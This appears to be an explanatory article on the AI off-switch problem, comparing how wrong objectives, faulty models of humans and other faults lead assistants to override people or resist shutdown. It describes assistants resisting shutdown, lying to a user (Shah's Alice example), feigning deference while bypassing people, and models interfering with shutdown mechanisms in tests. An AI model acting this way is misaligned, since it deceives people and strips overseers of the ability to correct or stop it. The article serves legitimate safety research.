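An assistant with a wrong objective might score 1 whenever the action goes ahead, regardless of how it affects her. Acting without waiting guarantees a score of 1. Waiting gives an expected score of 0.6 if she judges perfectly and 0.58 if she is right 90% of the time, because she will sometimes stop it. No value of q makes waiting the better choice. Her decision still carries information about U, but the assistant's objective doesn't include U, so that information gives it no reason to defer.

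*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Given certain assumptions about its preferences, such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

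Human-model error leads to the same action for a different reason. Suppose the assistant has the right objective but trained with a simulated human who pressed the switch at random, so q was 0.5. It expects waiting to yield 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1 and acting to yield 2, so it overrides a real person who is right nine times out of ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a randomly pressed switch to a lightning strike, since neither depends on whether the action is good.

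This error tends to persist because an assistant that bypasses a person never finds out what she would have decided, so it can't discover how reliable she is. The workshop assistant at least saw which tool its partner used in the end.

A simulated human who never presses the switch is probably more common than one who presses it at random. With such a partner, waiting and acting both yield 2, so the training reward favours neither. If waiting causes even a slight delay that lowers the reward, acting scores higher. This may be why the shop assistant that Bao and colleagues trained with clear simulated customers mostly stopped asking again when masking removed a customer's "yes". Waiting for permission is a similar habit to waiting at the off switch, although a lost "yes" is not an order to stop.

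False beliefs unrelated to the off switch can also end deference. Suppose a good action is worth 10 to the person, a bad one −10, and switching the assistant off 0. An assistant that has practised with a perfectly regular partner may be 95% sure an action is good when it should be 60% sure. Even if it knows that the person is right 90% of the time, it expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from waiting for her decision. It therefore acts, and she gets 2 on average instead of the 5 she would get if it waited.

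She may not be able to correct such an assistant's belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses assistants that assume a person acts only for her own immediate ends. If her action would be a best one under two different goals, that single action can't make the assistant certain which goal is hers, however rational she is. The robot that Milli and Dragan described has this problem. After one walk along the pavement, the robot that models her as literal is two thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. If crossing the grass is worth 3 when allowed and −1 when forbidden, it will still cross, since ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1 is positive.

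The argument is that the assistant will compare two estimates and choose the higher, so it is little use for predicting what an assistant will do if it lacks the skill to form the estimates or act on them. Such an assistant may not recognise "hang on" as an order to stop, or may ask permission for one thing and then do another. If it tries to wait for her decision but misses a quarter of her orders to stop, she gets 4.25 on average instead of 5. But an assistant that only lacks skill has no reason to interfere with a switch that cuts its power.

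Some assistants may defer out of habit. If the simulated human's stop signal always came before a penalty for carrying on, the assistant may have learned to stop at that signal without considering whether it should. It will then obey a toddler as readily as an adult, and may not stop when a real person words the order differently.

| Assistant | Expects from acting | Expects from waiting | What it does | What she gets on average |
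|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2 | 5 | Waits | 5 |
| Wrong objective | 1 | 0.58 | Acts | 2 |
| Believes her decisions are random | 2 | 1 | Acts | 2 |
| Is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure | 9 | 8.5 | Acts | 2 |
| Misses a quarter of her orders to stop | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate | Tries to wait | 4.25 |
| Obeys the simulated human's stop signal | No estimate | No estimate | Waits for that signal | 5 if she uses the signal, 2 if not |

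A misspecified reward can even give an assistant a reason to keep the person from acting. Laidlaw and colleagues describe such a reward in their work on training a Minecraft assistant with PPO. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant first learned to build almost nothing. To encourage building, they tried rewarding it only for its own actions instead of for everything it and the human did. In a footnote, they warn that training on this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can act instead.

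Suppose a house needs 100 blocks and the person would place 60 of them. The shared reward is 100 whoever places them. The own-action reward is 40 if she places her 60, and as much as 100 if the assistant keeps her from placing any. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report any assistant doing this. Switching to the own-action reward raised the assistant's share of the house only from 2.2% to 3.5%, and their final method used the shared reward.

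### Which fault is more dangerous

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence. A capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. They also worry that an advanced system with a wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic she always met friends in restaurants, and the assistant learned to book them. During the pandemic she asks for a video call instead. The assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry, and when she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus, and she gives in. Her attempt to correct the assistant didn't involve an off switch, and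 it failed because the assistant had the skill to talk her out of it.

Better predictions can make this worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes the same argument about planning towards a wrong goal in general. In the off-switch game, an assistant with the wrong objective gets 0.58 on average if it always waits for a person who is right 90% of the time. If it could predict each of her decisions, it could ask when she was going to agree and bypass her when she wasn't. It would then get 1 every time, and it would look deferential in the 58% of cases where it asked. Developers who gave it a more accurate model of people would see every request for permission approved. The same paper also warns that penalising the misbehaviour people notice can teach a system to misbehave in ways they don't notice.

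An assistant can also have the right kind of goal and still resist correction because part of its model is wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and decides whether to follow it. The robot knows which features of an outcome might matter to the human, and uses her orders to learn how much each one matters. If its model is right, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and it does better if she sometimes makes mistakes. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

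If the robot's model is missing features, the robot is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant features make it more obedient and don't hurt its performance in the long run. Training with simulated humans could easily leave features out. If every simulated customer cared only about price and speed, an assistant couldn't make sense of a real customer who delays an order to protect their privacy.

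Such a robot ignores any order that no preferences in its model could justify. In an example from Milli and colleagues, the options have feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever weights the human gives the two features, one of the outer options is at least as good as the middle one, so the robot never follows an order to take the middle one. Doing nothing is a middle option like this whenever the robot can also take some action or its exact opposite. A robot whose model has too few features can therefore easily end up ignoring an order to stop.

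Milli and colleagues also examined what happens when the robot is wrong about how reliable the human is. A robot that uses the weights under which her past orders were most probable acts the same despite this error. The optimal robot, which combines her orders with prior beliefs, may act differently. This is a problem for training with a fixed simulated human, because such training optimizes the robot's response to that human and so pushes it toward the less robust of the two designs.

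One proposed safeguard is for the robot to obey every order for an initial period and check how many of those orders its model would have led it to follow. If the number is too low, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, an initial period of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the results of the others.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that checking a system's predictions of human choices fails as a safeguard if the fault lies elsewhere, such as in the system's perception. For example, a system might be unable to tell two actions apart and always perform the worse one. It would see the human repeatedly choose what looks like a single action, predict that choice perfectly and pass the check. If the better action was shutting down, the system would never obey an order to do so. This failure of perception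 could have consequences as bad as those of a wrong objective.

Carey's main example is a programming error. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. In one system out of ten, a programmer has flipped the sign, so the system computes 2 + 52θ. It then computes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, and takes it whatever the human advises. In 5% of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These games lower the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, because no action is really worth more than 2, so the average is negative.

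A stop button doesn't help, because the system assumes that the human nearly always gives the best order. It calculates that continuing is best for either value of θ, so it can only treat an order to stop as one of her rare mistakes. The faulty system is still uncertain about θ and still learns from people, but it isn't uncertain about the part that is wrong.

If the programmers hard-code the system to stop on command, the human can order the safe action first and stop any system that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. The difficulty returns if the system finds a way around the button. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what it would have received by carrying on, it will avoid the button for even a trivial gain.

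The off-switch theorem holds only if the whole prior and reward function are right, but a shutdown button is most useful when they aren't. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

The two sides make partly different comparisons. Langosco and colleagues compare a wrong goal with incompetence, while Milli and Carey compare a correct model with a faulty one. The sign error Carey describes is a misspecified reward, but a trained assistant that had learned a reversed objective would behave the same way. Carey also notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble.

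In the off-switch table above, the person loses 3 whether the assistant has a wrong objective or a human-model error. Suppose instead that the action has only a 5% chance of being good, so acting gives her −9 on average. An assistant that believes her decisions are random expects −4.5 from waiting and 0 from switching itself off, so it switches off. The assistant with the wrong objective still gets 1 from acting, so it acts and she loses 9. A false belief about her judgement can't by itself make an assistant do something it expects to harm her.

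That protection disappears if the assistant has also misread what she wants and puts the chance of a good outcome at 95%. She then loses the same 9. The two mistakes are likely to occur together, because an assistant trained with one simulated human learned both beliefs from that partner.

On balance, a wrong objective is the worse fault in a capable assistant. Better data and more skill can cure human-model error, but they may help an assistant pursue a wrong goal more effectively. Human-model error is still serious, because people correct an assistant through what they say and do, and an assistant with this fault misinterprets those signals.

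### Russell's argument and what training delivers

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, has built a general proposal for safe AI on this reasoning. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. People can't write down everything they care about, so any fixed objective is likely to leave something out. A machine that allows for this has a reason to accept correction. *How to make AI that works, for us*, in BBC Science Focus, says machines are certain to benefit us "if they solve" a formally defined problem, so the guarantee is conditional.

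The main objection concerns that condition. The principles describe the solution to a game, while training produces a network that scored well with a simulated human, perhaps through habits that suit only that partner. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) raised the general problem that a trained system's own objective might differ from the one used to train it. The impossibility results of Friedl and colleagues imply that good behaviour in training can't rule out such a difference.

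The objection is weaker against AssistanceZero's search procedure, which has the uncertainty built in by design, but it applies fully when the policy head acts alone.

Built-in uncertainty also has to cover the part of the goal that is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between Russell's group at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that doubts the proposal will work. In the article's example, an AI trying to optimise human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. It would have a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but no reason to let them stop it making paperclips. Like Carey's faulty system, it is uncertain about a parameter, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the mistake in its goal.

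Shah and colleagues discuss a way to use uncertainty without knowing which goal a network has learned. Developers would keep many models that all behave well in training, and have the system defer to a human whenever the models disagree. In the workshop, "fetch the needed tool" and "fetch the glanced-at tool" both fit the training rounds. When someone looks at the screwdriver and says "hammer", models with these two goals disagree, so the assistant asks. But a system that requires all the models to agree may ask all the time, while one that takes a weighted vote depends on how the developers set the weights.

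Another response is to stop deriving deference from the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task. He proves that such an agent defers in a single round of the off-switch game even when it can't observe everything. A wrong task objective would then no longer outweigh an order to stop. But the proof applies to an agent that already has these five objectives, so developers would still need to establish that training had produced one.

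### Shutdown tests on trained systems

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an assistant with a simulated human in an assistance game and then tests whether it lets a different person switch it off. The claims about how each fault affects deference therefore rest on calculation.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises some tests of shutdown behaviour in general-purpose language models. In questionnaires by Perez and colleagues (2023), larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and further training on human feedback increased the stated preference for avoiding shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave leading models an unfinished task, tools and an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task.

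At least two of the faults could explain that interference. A model whose objective is to complete tasks does worse on that objective if it stops early. A model that aims to do what its user wants, but has only practised with users who wanted the task finished, may mistake the shutdown for an accident. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* has a small model choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios and, for similar reasons, doesn't treat a preference for "keep" as proof of a motive to survive.

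The rule that an assistant should defer when q exceeds p suggests how to tell these explanations apart. An investigator could vary the reliability of the person giving the order and show the assistant her record of past decisions. An assistant with the right objective and accurate beliefs should defer more as her record improves, and less as its own evidence about the action gets stronger. One that wrongly expects people to press the switch at random should override her at first, then defer as it sees her record, unless its belief is fixed. The record should make no difference to an assistant that gains whenever the action goes ahead, or to one that stops out of habit. Changing the wording of the order would distinguish those two, since only the habit depends on the words. *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides a method for turning any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, so these tests may not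 need new environments.
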